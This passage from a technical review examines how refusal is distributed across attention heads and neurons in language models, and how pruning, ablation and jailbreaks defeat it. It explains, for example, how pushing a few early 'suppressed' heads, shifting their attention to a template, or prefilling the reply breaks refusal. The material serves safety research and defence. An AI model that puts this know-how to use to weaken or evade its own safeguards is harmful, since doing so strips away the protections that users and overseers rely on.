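Further pruning stops a model from producing valid text before it makes the model comply with harmful requests. Ying and colleagues removed increasing shares of the top-ranked neurons from a protected Llama-3.2-1B. At 5%, the harm classifier labelled 18 outputs harmful, and 68% of all outputs were still valid text. At 10%, no outputs were valid, but the classifier still labelled 16 of them harmful. Counts this low are therefore close to the number the classifier produces by mistake.

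### How much of the benefit comes from the masks?

Ying and colleagues also trained versions without masks and versions with the same number of randomly chosen neurons masked. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 313 after pruning.

| Model | Original | No mask | Random mask | Safety neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |
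| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |

In the two Qwen models, almost all the improvement comes from masking the right neurons. This is the clearest evidence that training with parts switched off can produce redundancy that ordinary refusal training doesn't.

The poor results with random masks are a reason for caution about head dropout, which also switches parts off at random. The comparison is inexact because Huang and colleagues switch off half the heads and draw a new mask for every batch, whereas Ying and colleagues masked between about 2,500 and 4,000 neurons, a small share of the total. A random mask that covers half the heads will nearly always include some important ones. It would still be worth training a model with a version of head dropout that always switches off the highest-scoring heads, since an attacker would target those.

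Xie and colleagues' own control gave a very different result. In Qwen2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning and two partial versions of their method (one with only the fixed mask, one with only the dropout) left between 21 and 38 harmful answers after pruning, compared with 279 for the original model and 9 for the full method. Plain fine-tuning therefore achieved at least 89% of the full method's improvement, and the fixed mask and dropout together accounted for the rest.

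One likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of training. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 harmful prompts and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 20 times higher than Ying and colleagues. Heavy refusal training may change so much of a network that refusal spreads even without masks, while light training may leave refusal where it was unless masks are used. This is only a guess, because the models also differ. Running both recipes on one model, with and without masks, would settle it. The disagreement also makes the missing control for head dropout more important. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate that Xie and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-7B, but far fewer harmful instructions.

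### A proof that assumes independence

Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that their method lowers the attack success rate. They assume that an attacker can exploit each available safety neuron with probability α, independently of the others, and that exploiting any one of them is enough. With s neurons available, the attacker succeeds with probability

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s

Their method switches off a fraction ρ of the safety neurons, which leaves (1 − ρ)s neurons for the attacker to exploit and so lowers P. For example, with α = 0.05 and s = 20, P is 64%, and halving the number of neurons lowers it to 40%.

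This formula is a poor model of redundancy because it treats every extra neuron as another way for an attack to succeed. If training spread safety from 20 neurons to 100, P would rise to 99%. When parts are redundant, an attacker has to defeat most of them, so adding more should help. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't affect the masked neurons, but they are switched off only in training and are active in the released model. Finally, it assumes that neurons fail independently, which rules out the most worrying case, where one prompt or one direction affects many neurons together. The experimental results don't depend on the proof, but the proof gives no extra reason to expect them to hold against new attacks.

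### Which kinds of independence the tests cover

| Method | Independence under removal | Independence over inputs | Independence under chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-head dropout | Zeroing of re-ranked heads | Not measured | Four jailbreaks, no control for extra training |
| NeuronGuard | Pruning, including repeated pruning | Not measured | Five jailbreaks, with a control |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | Four attacks on components or directions, plus repeated pruning | Not measured | No jailbreak prompts |
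| Mask2Shield | Two pruning attacks | Not measured | No jailbreak prompts |

There is good evidence of independence under removal for neurons, since several groups ranked the neurons again after training and still found refusal hard to prune away. The evidence for heads is weaker because it comes from one study that used one ablation method. The jailbreak results are encouraging, but none of the attacks was designed to defeat these methods, and an unknown part of the improvement is due to extra refusal training.

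Nobody has measured independence over inputs, although the data for heads should be easy to collect. Huang and colleagues could use signed scores on a few thousand plainly worded requests to calculate how strongly the heads' contributions correlate before and after training. If dropout leaves that correlation unchanged, adding more heads will soon stop making refusal more reliable, even on undisguised requests.

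## When a head is removed, do others take over?

Some models seem to have a little spare capacity even without head dropout, which is meant to build it in. When researchers ablate a head, later components often change in ways that partly compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair. The amount of redundancy this provides depends on what the later components were doing before the ablation.

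### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first clear case of other heads taking over in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. They gave the model sentences like "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom handed a ball to", which should end with "Anna". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

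Three heads in layers 9 and 10 promoted the right name most strongly. They attended to it and copied it to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. The researchers ablated all three at once, replacing each output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now promoted the right name. They called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong name.

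Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups matter. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the name movers and also froze the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had partly compensated for the ablation. But the backups as a group were already contributing before any heads were ablated.

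Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout during training, which would have rewarded the model for working even when parts were missing. If so, head dropout would strengthen an effect that ordinary dropout had already started.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still increase it.

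They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete played, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it recompute. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also disrupt later ones.

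Two changes explained the gap. When one attention layer was removed, a later one often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the feed-forward blocks.

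It is odd that a model tolerates damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make this tolerance useful.

### Repair on ordinary text

All of these experiments used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small open model. They defined

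Self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it didn't fully make up for the removed head. Even for the same head, the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair more than made up for the removal, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and they identified two mechanisms.

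One source of compensation is a side effect of rescaling. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the scores. Suppose the correct word scores 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream enough to scale up the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. For one head they examined closely, zeroing shortened the stream on every token they measured, while resampling shortened it on 91% of tokens. They suggest avoiding zero ablation for this reason. Huang and colleagues zeroed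 heads, so part of the robustness in their curves could come from rescaling.

The other mechanism is the one McGrath and colleagues saw in feed-forward blocks. If an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons at a time, which differed from prompt to prompt. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already reported an attention head in GPT-2 Small that works this way. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. Without the name movers it has less to suppress, which explains 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

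### Refusal features that were inactive at first

None of those experiments involved refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the causes of refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few "features", drawn from tens of thousands of fixed directions, many of which match a recognisable topic.

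The experiment used 861 harmful requests to search for features whose ablation would make the model comply. The search began with the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that barely affected the probability of a reply starting with "I", as in "I can't". This left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

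Prakash and colleagues then checked whether the selected features were active on the prompts where they seemed to matter. They found 77 inactive features in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, but when the researchers left these features out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They infer that ablating the active features caused the inactive ones to switch on and restore refusal.

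This is the best evidence that refusal has backup components, but there are two reasons to be cautious. First, an autoencoder records a feature as exactly zero unless it passes a cut-off, so a direction that strengthens gradually can look as if it has switched on. Second, in Llama, 74% of the features that came on did so at fixed tokens of the prompt format, nearly all of them at the marker that opens every input. Attention heads only carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the words of a request can't affect the vector at that marker. Features that came on there were probably reacting to the ablation, not to anything harmful in the request.

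When Prakash and colleagues forced these features to be active on harmless questions, Gemma called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it, while Llama produced only scattered "no"s. The features may therefore push a model towards refusal in general rather than give it a second way to recognise harmful requests. The exact counts are also unreliable, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

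Any self-repair of refusal is limited, since ablating a few dozen heads still defeated refusal in the four models that Huang and colleagues tested. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* lists self-repair as one reason that removing the heads that suppress refusal can't fully fix a model's safety.

### The dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the signal the researcher removed. On their account, these components seem to step in because their opposition weakens when the signal is gone, not because they are reacting to damage.

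Ablation alone can't test whether other heads take over, because it compares only two states of the model. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They gave four chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the verdict.

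Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. A dose of λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. At λ = 0 it is midway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model received.

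Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so a(λ) = 4 + 2λ. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 is a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, well past the full reversal at −1. A researcher who ablates a component therefore applies a dose they didn't choose, and it varies from prompt to prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues used mean ablation on one of GPT-2 Small's name movers, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

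They then measured how much each later component r supported the right verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, because its contribution moves against the core's.

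One counterweight in Gemma had own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. In the normal model it contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, which pushes against the correct verdict. When the core's signal is removed it contributes −0.33, and when the signal is reversed it contributes −0.33 + 0.73 = +0.40. Someone who saw only the −1.06 and the +0.40 would think that a dormant component had taken over. The contribution of a true standby component would stay flat while the core was working and rise only after the signal fell below some level.

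Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line on three doses (1, 0 and −1), then tested it on doses of ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Rescaling of the residual stream accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

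The new doses lay between the old ones, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted them reasonably well, and a slightly bent curve did better than the line. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the responses are gradual than that they are linear. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't apply to the whole network.

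#### Does the law explain the backup heads?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, using doses on two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Five of the seven were backup name movers. Two other backups barely responded and may do so only when the third name mover is also missing.

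This seems to conflict more with how Gong and colleagues describe the backups, as parts that come into use after a failure, than with what they measured. They also found a gradual response, which grew as they removed one, two and then three name movers. A negative slope doesn't mean that a head normally works against the right answer. A head with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the normal model and 0.3 when the core's signal is gone. That increase makes the head a useful kind of backup, even though it was already active.

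Nobody has run the dose test on refusal. Ahmad and colleagues list recovery after refusal ablation among the cases their account might explain, but say they have no evidence for it. They say a component that has almost no connection to the core in the normal model and becomes active only under ablation would refute their account. The silent features that Prakash and colleagues found could be an example. Applying several doses to the active features, and measuring the silent ones without the autoencoder's cut-off, would show whether the silent features switch on or strengthen gradually.

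### Standby spares and standing counterweights

The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines a standby unit as one that stays idle until a sensing and switching system detects that the active unit has failed and switches the standby in. A counterweight isn't a spare in this sense, because it is always working against the active unit, and losing that unit only removes what it opposes.

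Ablating the main heads may not reveal whether a model has a spare or a counterweight. The table shows two hypothetical models that refuse whenever the refusal signal is at least 40. In each, a main group of heads supplies 80. In the first model, other heads supply 20, and a spare supplies 40 if the main group fails. In the second, other heads supply 60, and a counterweight subtracts half of what the main group adds.

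| What the researcher removes | Model with a spare | Model with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 + 20 + 0 = 100 | 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 |
| Main group | 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 | 0 + 60 − 0 = 60 |
| Spare or counterweight only | 80 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| Both | 20 | 60 |

Removing the main group lowers the signal from 100 to 60 in both models, and both still refuse. The first does so because it has a spare, while the second does so because its other heads were already supplying 60, and the counterweight adds nothing to that. The researcher can tell the models apart by removing the spare or the counterweight. Without its spare, the first model no longer refuses once the main group is removed, whereas the second refuses more strongly without its counterweight.

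Both arrangements have weaknesses. A spare head helps only if something triggers it, and that trigger would have to rely on the residual stream, which the prompt shapes. A jailbreak that weakens the main heads without silencing them might therefore never trigger the spare. A counterweight head needs no trigger, but it works against refusal in normal use, so an input that strengthened it would make refusal less likely.

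### Why ablation understates a head's importance

In both hypothetical models, the main group writes 80 units towards refusal, but ablating it lowers the signal by only 40. Any score based on ablation, including the one Zhou and colleagues used, would count only half of what the group writes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) likewise warns that a negative ablation result alone isn't evidence that a component is unimportant.

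Rushing and Nanda think this is a modest problem for finding the most important components, since a few matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. It is more serious for redundancy, where we want to know the size of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also point out that it is unclear what a head's true effect would be if the rest of the model perfectly compensated for its removal.

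Backup heads are even harder to find than main heads. Gong and colleagues prove that an idle backup and an irrelevant component can be indistinguishable on every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore ablate the main group first, then look for components whose own ablation has become more damaging. In GPT-2 Small, this method scored 0.94 at separating known backups from other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. On a wider set of tasks, the rankings from Gong and colleagues' method correlated only weakly with measured repair, at 0.12 on average.

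Their freezing experiment would be a good test of head dropout. After training, a researcher could ablate the top refusal heads while holding all the other heads at their normal outputs. If the model still refused, the heads that were already working would be providing enough refusal signal. If it stopped refusing, any tolerance of ablation it showed without freezing would depend on other heads changing their behaviour, and the next step would be to find out what makes them change.

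### What surviving an ablation shows

Ablation damages the model but leaves the prompt unchanged. When the model still refuses a plainly worded harmful request, the remaining heads have had the same clear evidence of harm as before. The test therefore shows at most that these heads can produce a refusal without the ablated ones, whether a backup head, a counteracting head or spare capacity is responsible.

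Wang and colleagues' analysis suggested that GPT-2 Small finds the right name partly by noticing that the wrong one appears twice. They then added a sentence that repeated the right name, so that both names appeared twice. The model's average margin in favour of the right name fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase.

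Removing the three most important heads reduced the model's margin by 5%, while adding one sentence reduced it by 65% with every head and backup in place. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand why, but a likely reason is that the sentence spoiled a clue that both the name movers and their backups relied on. They found the sentence by hand, in a task where nobody had trained the model to resist attack.

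## Do jailbreaks disable many safety heads through one cause?

Jailbreaks may defeat refusal by changing the output of many intact heads, which is how one extra sentence misled GPT-2 Small. To investigate this, Yin and colleagues compared each head's contribution to refusal on plain harmful requests with its contribution on disguised versions that got a harmful answer.

### Tracing refusal back to each head

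The study started with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts of several types, including strings found by automated search, long series of examples and rewrites by another language model. It kept a prompt only if the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. This left 378 pairs of plain and disguised requests for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. Harmless instructions provided a baseline.

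For each model, they took a refusal direction r from a middle layer (layer 14 in Llama-2-7B and layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, counting from 0). Let a_h be the average that head h forms before multiplying by W_O, so that O_h = W_O a_h. The head's push along r is then

r · O_h = r · (W_O a_h) = (W_Oᵀ r) · a_h

The vector W_Oᵀ r is therefore the direction inside the head that produces refusal. The same step works for the matrix W_V, which gives the direction in the head's input that leads to refusal. Adding these up over all the heads in layer l gives a refusal direction for the layer below:

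r_(l−1) = Σ_h W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ r_l

Yin and colleagues repeated this down to layer 0. Their score can find early heads that push towards refusal only through later heads, which the projection score used by Huang and colleagues cannot.

The scores are rough, especially for the earliest layers. The method leaves out the feed-forward blocks and ignores how strongly later heads attend to an early head's output. It also includes only paths that pass through a head in every layer, although much of a head's output stays in the residual stream unchanged.

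### Sorting heads by overlap

Each head now has three sets of scores, for harmless, harmful and successfully disguised requests. Yin and colleagues smoothed each set into a curve and measured how much two curves, p and q, have in common:

Overlap = ∫ min(p(s), q(s)) ds

The overlap is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they share no values. For two bell curves of equal width, it is 0.5 when their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

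Yin and colleagues counted a head as responding to harm if its scores on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared that head's scores on plain and disguised requests. If these overlapped by more than 0.5, they classed the head as stable. Otherwise, they classed it as suppressed if its average score fell on the disguised requests and strengthened if it rose. The last column of the table comes from a smaller follow-up on a larger model.

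| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of requests | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Stable | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Strengthened | 19 | 17 | 83 |

Successful attacks suppressed 24% of the heads that respond to harm in Llama-2-7B and 18% in each of the Llama-3 models. In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while most of the strengthened heads are in layers 5 to 12.

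These counts depend heavily on the cut-off, but the numbers of suppressed and strengthened heads stay roughly equal. In Llama-3-8B, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and 8 strengthened ones, 0.6 gives 45 and 51, and 0.9, which includes nearly every head examined, gives 207 of each. We would expect roughly this balance if jailbreaks moved each head in an arbitrary direction, and it is strong evidence against a cause that weakens all the heads together.

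Within the suppressed group, though, many heads must change on the same prompt. Yin and colleagues pooled several types of attack, so different types could have weakened different heads among the 21, but the cut-off limits how far this can go. If a head behaved normally in half or more of the attacks, its scores on plain and disguised requests would overlap by at least 0.5, and it wouldn't be in the group. Each of the 21 heads must therefore behave differently in more than half of the attacks, so an attack affects more than ten of them on average, and possibly many more. Correlating the heads' scores across the 176 pairs would show how closely they fall together.

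The comparison also includes no failed attacks. If the same heads fall just as far when the model still refuses a disguised request, their fall can't explain why some jailbreaks succeed and others don't. Yin and colleagues discarded more than 9,000 prompts that could help check this, although the model had already answered the plain versions of some of them.

### What the attack template does

To see why some heads fall and others rise, Yin and colleagues divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. A head's output is a weighted average over tokens, so its score is a sum with one term per token:

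Contribution of token k = (attention to k) × (how strongly k's content points towards refusal)

They measured the second factor in standard deviations from the head's usual value on harmless requests. They then added up the contributions from the words of the original request and, separately, those from the attack template around it.

The words of the request contributed little in either group, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The template's median contribution was about −1.5 in suppressed heads and +1.5 in strengthened ones, so the same text lowered one group and raised the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the template's medians were about −4 and +2.

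A hypothetical pair of heads shows how this can happen. On a plain request, both put all their attention on the request and take a value of 3 from it. A template then draws 80% of their attention. Head A takes −2 from the template and head B takes +4, so their scores become

Head A: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0

Head B: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8

Both heads have lost most of their attention to the request, for the same reason. They end up far apart because they respond differently to the text they attend to instead.

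Yin and colleagues take the strengthened heads as a sign that the model still represents harm during a successful attack, and they built a detector that relies on such surviving signals. But if the extra activity comes from the template, these heads may be responding to its unusual wording rather than to the harmful request. However, by layer 5 the vector at a template token can already contain information that earlier heads copied from the request, so some of the template's contribution may reflect the request's harmfulness. Wrapping harmless requests in the same templates would help to separate these explanations. If the heads' activity rose just as much, they would be responding to the template.

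### Pushing heads against refusal

With 21 heads falling and 17 rising, the changes might be expected to roughly cancel. The attacks succeeded anyway, so the suppressed heads probably matter more to refusal, or change by more in absolute terms. (The scores above are relative to each head's usual variation, so they can't simply be added up across heads.)

To test the suppressed heads directly, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, and subtracted a multiple of the refusal direction from the output of a growing number of these heads.

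| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with 8 suppressed heads pushed | 81.6% | 95.0% |
| With all the suppressed heads pushed | 83.7% | 99.5% |
| With the same total number of random heads pushed | 10.2% | 4.0% |

These heads are still active and push against refusal, so they are "Byzantine" in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's terms. The result shows that eight such heads can defeat refusal, but not that the model needs those eight heads in order to refuse.

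It is also unclear whether real jailbreaks push as hard as the experiment did. Yin and colleagues chose a push strong enough to have a clear effect without making the output unstable, and didn't match it to the fall they had measured under attack. A closer test would give each suppressed head the output it has on the disguised version of the same request. The reverse experiment, restoring the heads' normal outputs during a jailbreak, would show whether the attack depends on suppressing them. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing these heads is one sufficient way to cause a jailbreak.

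The random heads are a weak comparison because most of the suppressed heads are in the first four layers. Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that misdirecting even one early head can do a lot of damage. Random heads from the same layers, or stable heads that also respond to harm, would have been a fairer control.

#### The larger model

In Llama-3-70B, attack success was about 6% with no intervention, 7% with eight heads pushed, 76% with 20 and 97% with 40. We would expect such a flat and then steep curve if many heads add to one total and the model stops refusing when that total gets too low.

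Refusal therefore collapses in the larger model only after about five times as many heads are pushed as in Llama-3-8B. But the larger model also has five times as many heads (5,120 against 1,024), so the share pushed is about 0.8% in both. As in the hypothetical models with eight and 200 heads, having more heads helped against a push on a fixed number of them but not on a fixed share. Two models and 50 test requests are too few to establish a general rule.

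Real jailbreaks also worked less often on the larger model. Fewer than 0.5% of the 10,000 prompts produced a usable pair, compared with about 1.8% for Llama-3-8B. The number of heads could explain this, but so could more thorough safety training.

### Different attacks weaken different heads

In an earlier, simpler comparison, Huang and colleagues added up the refusal scores of the eight highest-scoring heads. The total was much lower for jailbreaks than for plain requests, for each type of attack and in all four of their models.

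Separating the attacks showed that each type weakened a different mix of heads, which can't be seen in Yin and colleagues' pooled data. In Llama-2, the random-search attack almost completely bypassed head 1 in layer 12, one of the most consistent refusal heads. It also raised the score of head 15 in layer 16, but the total still fell.

Because these scores are absolute values, that rise could also mean the head had started working against refusal. A head that goes from +4 to −4 would keep a score of 4, so the totals may understate how much refusal signal the attacks removed.

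The fall could also look too large if researchers choose heads for scoring highest on plain requests, because those heads will tend to score lower on almost any other input. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this with random text. They took the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction and recorded their outputs for the request alone, the request with a random string added, and the request with a string found by automated search. The outputs fell sharply only with the searched string, so neither the choice of heads nor the extra length can account for the drop.

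The two larger studies also examined mostly different heads. Yin and colleagues stopped at layer 14 in Llama-2, so they didn't examine the layer 16 heads that ranked near the top for Huang and colleagues. Both found that one prompt weakens several important heads at once, though neither found that every head weakens. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one way of choosing heads.

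### Attention as the shared cause

Arditi and colleagues also saw how the searched string weakened their eight heads. The heads attended mainly to the harmful instruction on plain requests, but their attention moved to the string when it was added. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so more attention to the string means less for the rest of the text.

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured this effect across every head in four chat models. For each head, it divided the attention paid to the harmful request with jailbreak text present by the attention paid without it. A value of 1 means the text made no difference. In Gemma-2-9B, the median was about 0.8 at the start of a string search and about 0.3 at the end. Adding text seems to have reduced the typical head's attention to the request by about a fifth, and the search then reduced it much further.

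The pattern was similar for evolved prompts and for long series of examples. Those attacks have no clear path from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues started with finished jailbreaks and blanked out random parts of the text. As they blanked out more, attention to the request recovered and the attacks succeeded less often.

Loss of attention to the harmful request is the best candidate for a shared cause, because it affects most heads and occurs in several types of attack. It is also compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding that heads move in opposite directions, since two heads can both attend less to the request and still produce different outputs. But Hu and colleagues mostly show that attention and refusal fall together. Their defence, which sharpens the attention weights so that fewer tokens receive most of the attention, did reduce attack success. As they point out, this could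 be because attention returns to the harmful request, or because it concentrates on the surrounding text and the model gives a harmless answer about that instead. Only the first explanation would show that the loss of attention had been suppressing refusal.

### Jailbreaks that leave the safety heads alone

An attack can also succeed by strengthening whatever competes with refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) examined a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text that has already begun. In Llama-2-7B, ablating certain heads made the attack succeed more often, as we would expect if those heads support refusal. Ablating others, such as head 17 in layer 13, made it succeed less often on all three sets of requests tested. These "continuation heads" help the attack, so a prompt that strengthened them could defeat refusal even if every safety head worked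 normally.

Some heads seem to matter for only one way of disguising a harmful request. *ASGuard* (2025) studied attacks that change the tense of a request and found heads in Llama-3.1 that detect tense. It proposes that the model still detects the harm but doesn't refuse, because the processing of tense bypasses refusal. Intervening only on the heads most responsive to tense worked less well than intervening on the full set, so even this narrow attack involves more than a few specialised heads.

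Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that different jailbreaks may work by changing different concepts inside the model. Their method takes a successful jailbreak and restores features from the plain request one at a time, each at a single token, until the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B this took six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

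A jailbreak can disturb many more components than need to be restored to bring back refusal. In the hypothetical model with 200 equal heads, an input that cuts every head's contribution by 65% lowers the signal from 100 to 35, just below the threshold of 40. Restoring one head adds back 0.325, so restoring 16 is enough to make the model refuse again, although the input weakened all 200. Kumar and Ahuja's result is therefore compatible with either a narrow cause or a broad one. Comparing which features they had to restore for different attacks would be more informative than the average number restored.

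### Removing a head versus changing the input

Refusal can fail without any loss in the heads discussed so far. The clearest case is an attack in which someone writes the first words of the model's reply. Information in a transformer only moves forward, so these words can't change any head's output at the end of the request, where Yin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues took their measurements. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, this attack reduced refusals from 100% to 3% of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that keeps refusing when any single head is removed.

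Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the forced words raised refusals from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other text was blocked instead, the refusal rate was 1%, so the forced words caused some of the effect. Blocking attention to them also cut the share of harmful answers from 64% to 25% in a version of the model with no safety training. The main cause therefore seems to be the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which safety training didn't create. The experiment blocked attention in every head at once, so we can't tell from it how many heads are involved.

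This attack requires control over the model's reply, which anyone running an open-weight model has but users of a chat service often don't. Srivastava and Panda found a similar contrast for inputs that come before the reply, but only in the two models whose highest-scoring heads were concentrated in fewer layers.

### A common but partial cause

Yin and colleagues' results fit the nuclear regulator's alpha-factor model better than Fleming's beta-factor model, because the shared cause affects only some of the parts. One template can weaken many of the suppressed heads together, but most of the other heads that respond to harm stay stable or become more active. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' activations was 44% lower under attack than on plain requests in Llama-2-7B and 28% lower in Llama-3-8B. These averages don't distinguish heads that push for refusal from heads that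 push against it, but they suggest that a large part of the signal remains during a successful jailbreak.

If that is right, spreading refusal could help against these particular attacks. Suppose the 118 heads that respond to harm in Llama-3-8B contributed equally to a signal of 100, with the usual threshold of 40. A jailbreak that silenced only the 21 suppressed heads would lower the signal to 82. To stop the model refusing, it would have to make each of those heads subtract more than twice as much from the signal as it normally adds. If the signal came entirely from those 21 heads, silencing them would reduce it to zero.

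This calculation assumes that the other 97 heads don't depend on the 21. Most of the suppressed heads are in the first few layers, and nearly every later component can use their output, so spreading refusal among later heads might leave the model just as dependent on the early ones. Yin and colleagues also used a single refusal direction and didn't examine the feed-forward blocks, which could be another shared point of failure.

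The calculation also assumes that the attack stays the same. The 21 heads are the ones that a particular collection of jailbreaks weakened in a particular model, and nothing suggests that the other 97 are immune. If training moved refusal onto those heads, an attacker could search for wording that weakens them instead. Repeating Yin and colleagues' analysis on a model trained with head dropout, using jailbreaks found against that model, would show whether the share of suppressed heads has fallen or different heads are suppressed instead.

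## Do the heads all feed one refusal direction?

A jailbreak reaches all the heads through their shared input. The heads may also share a weak point on the output side if they all feed one refusal direction. Disrupting that direction could stop refusal even if every head still worked. Similarly, a plant's cooling pumps may have separate rooms and power supplies, but if they all push water into one pipe, a break in that pipe stops the cooling while every pump is still running.

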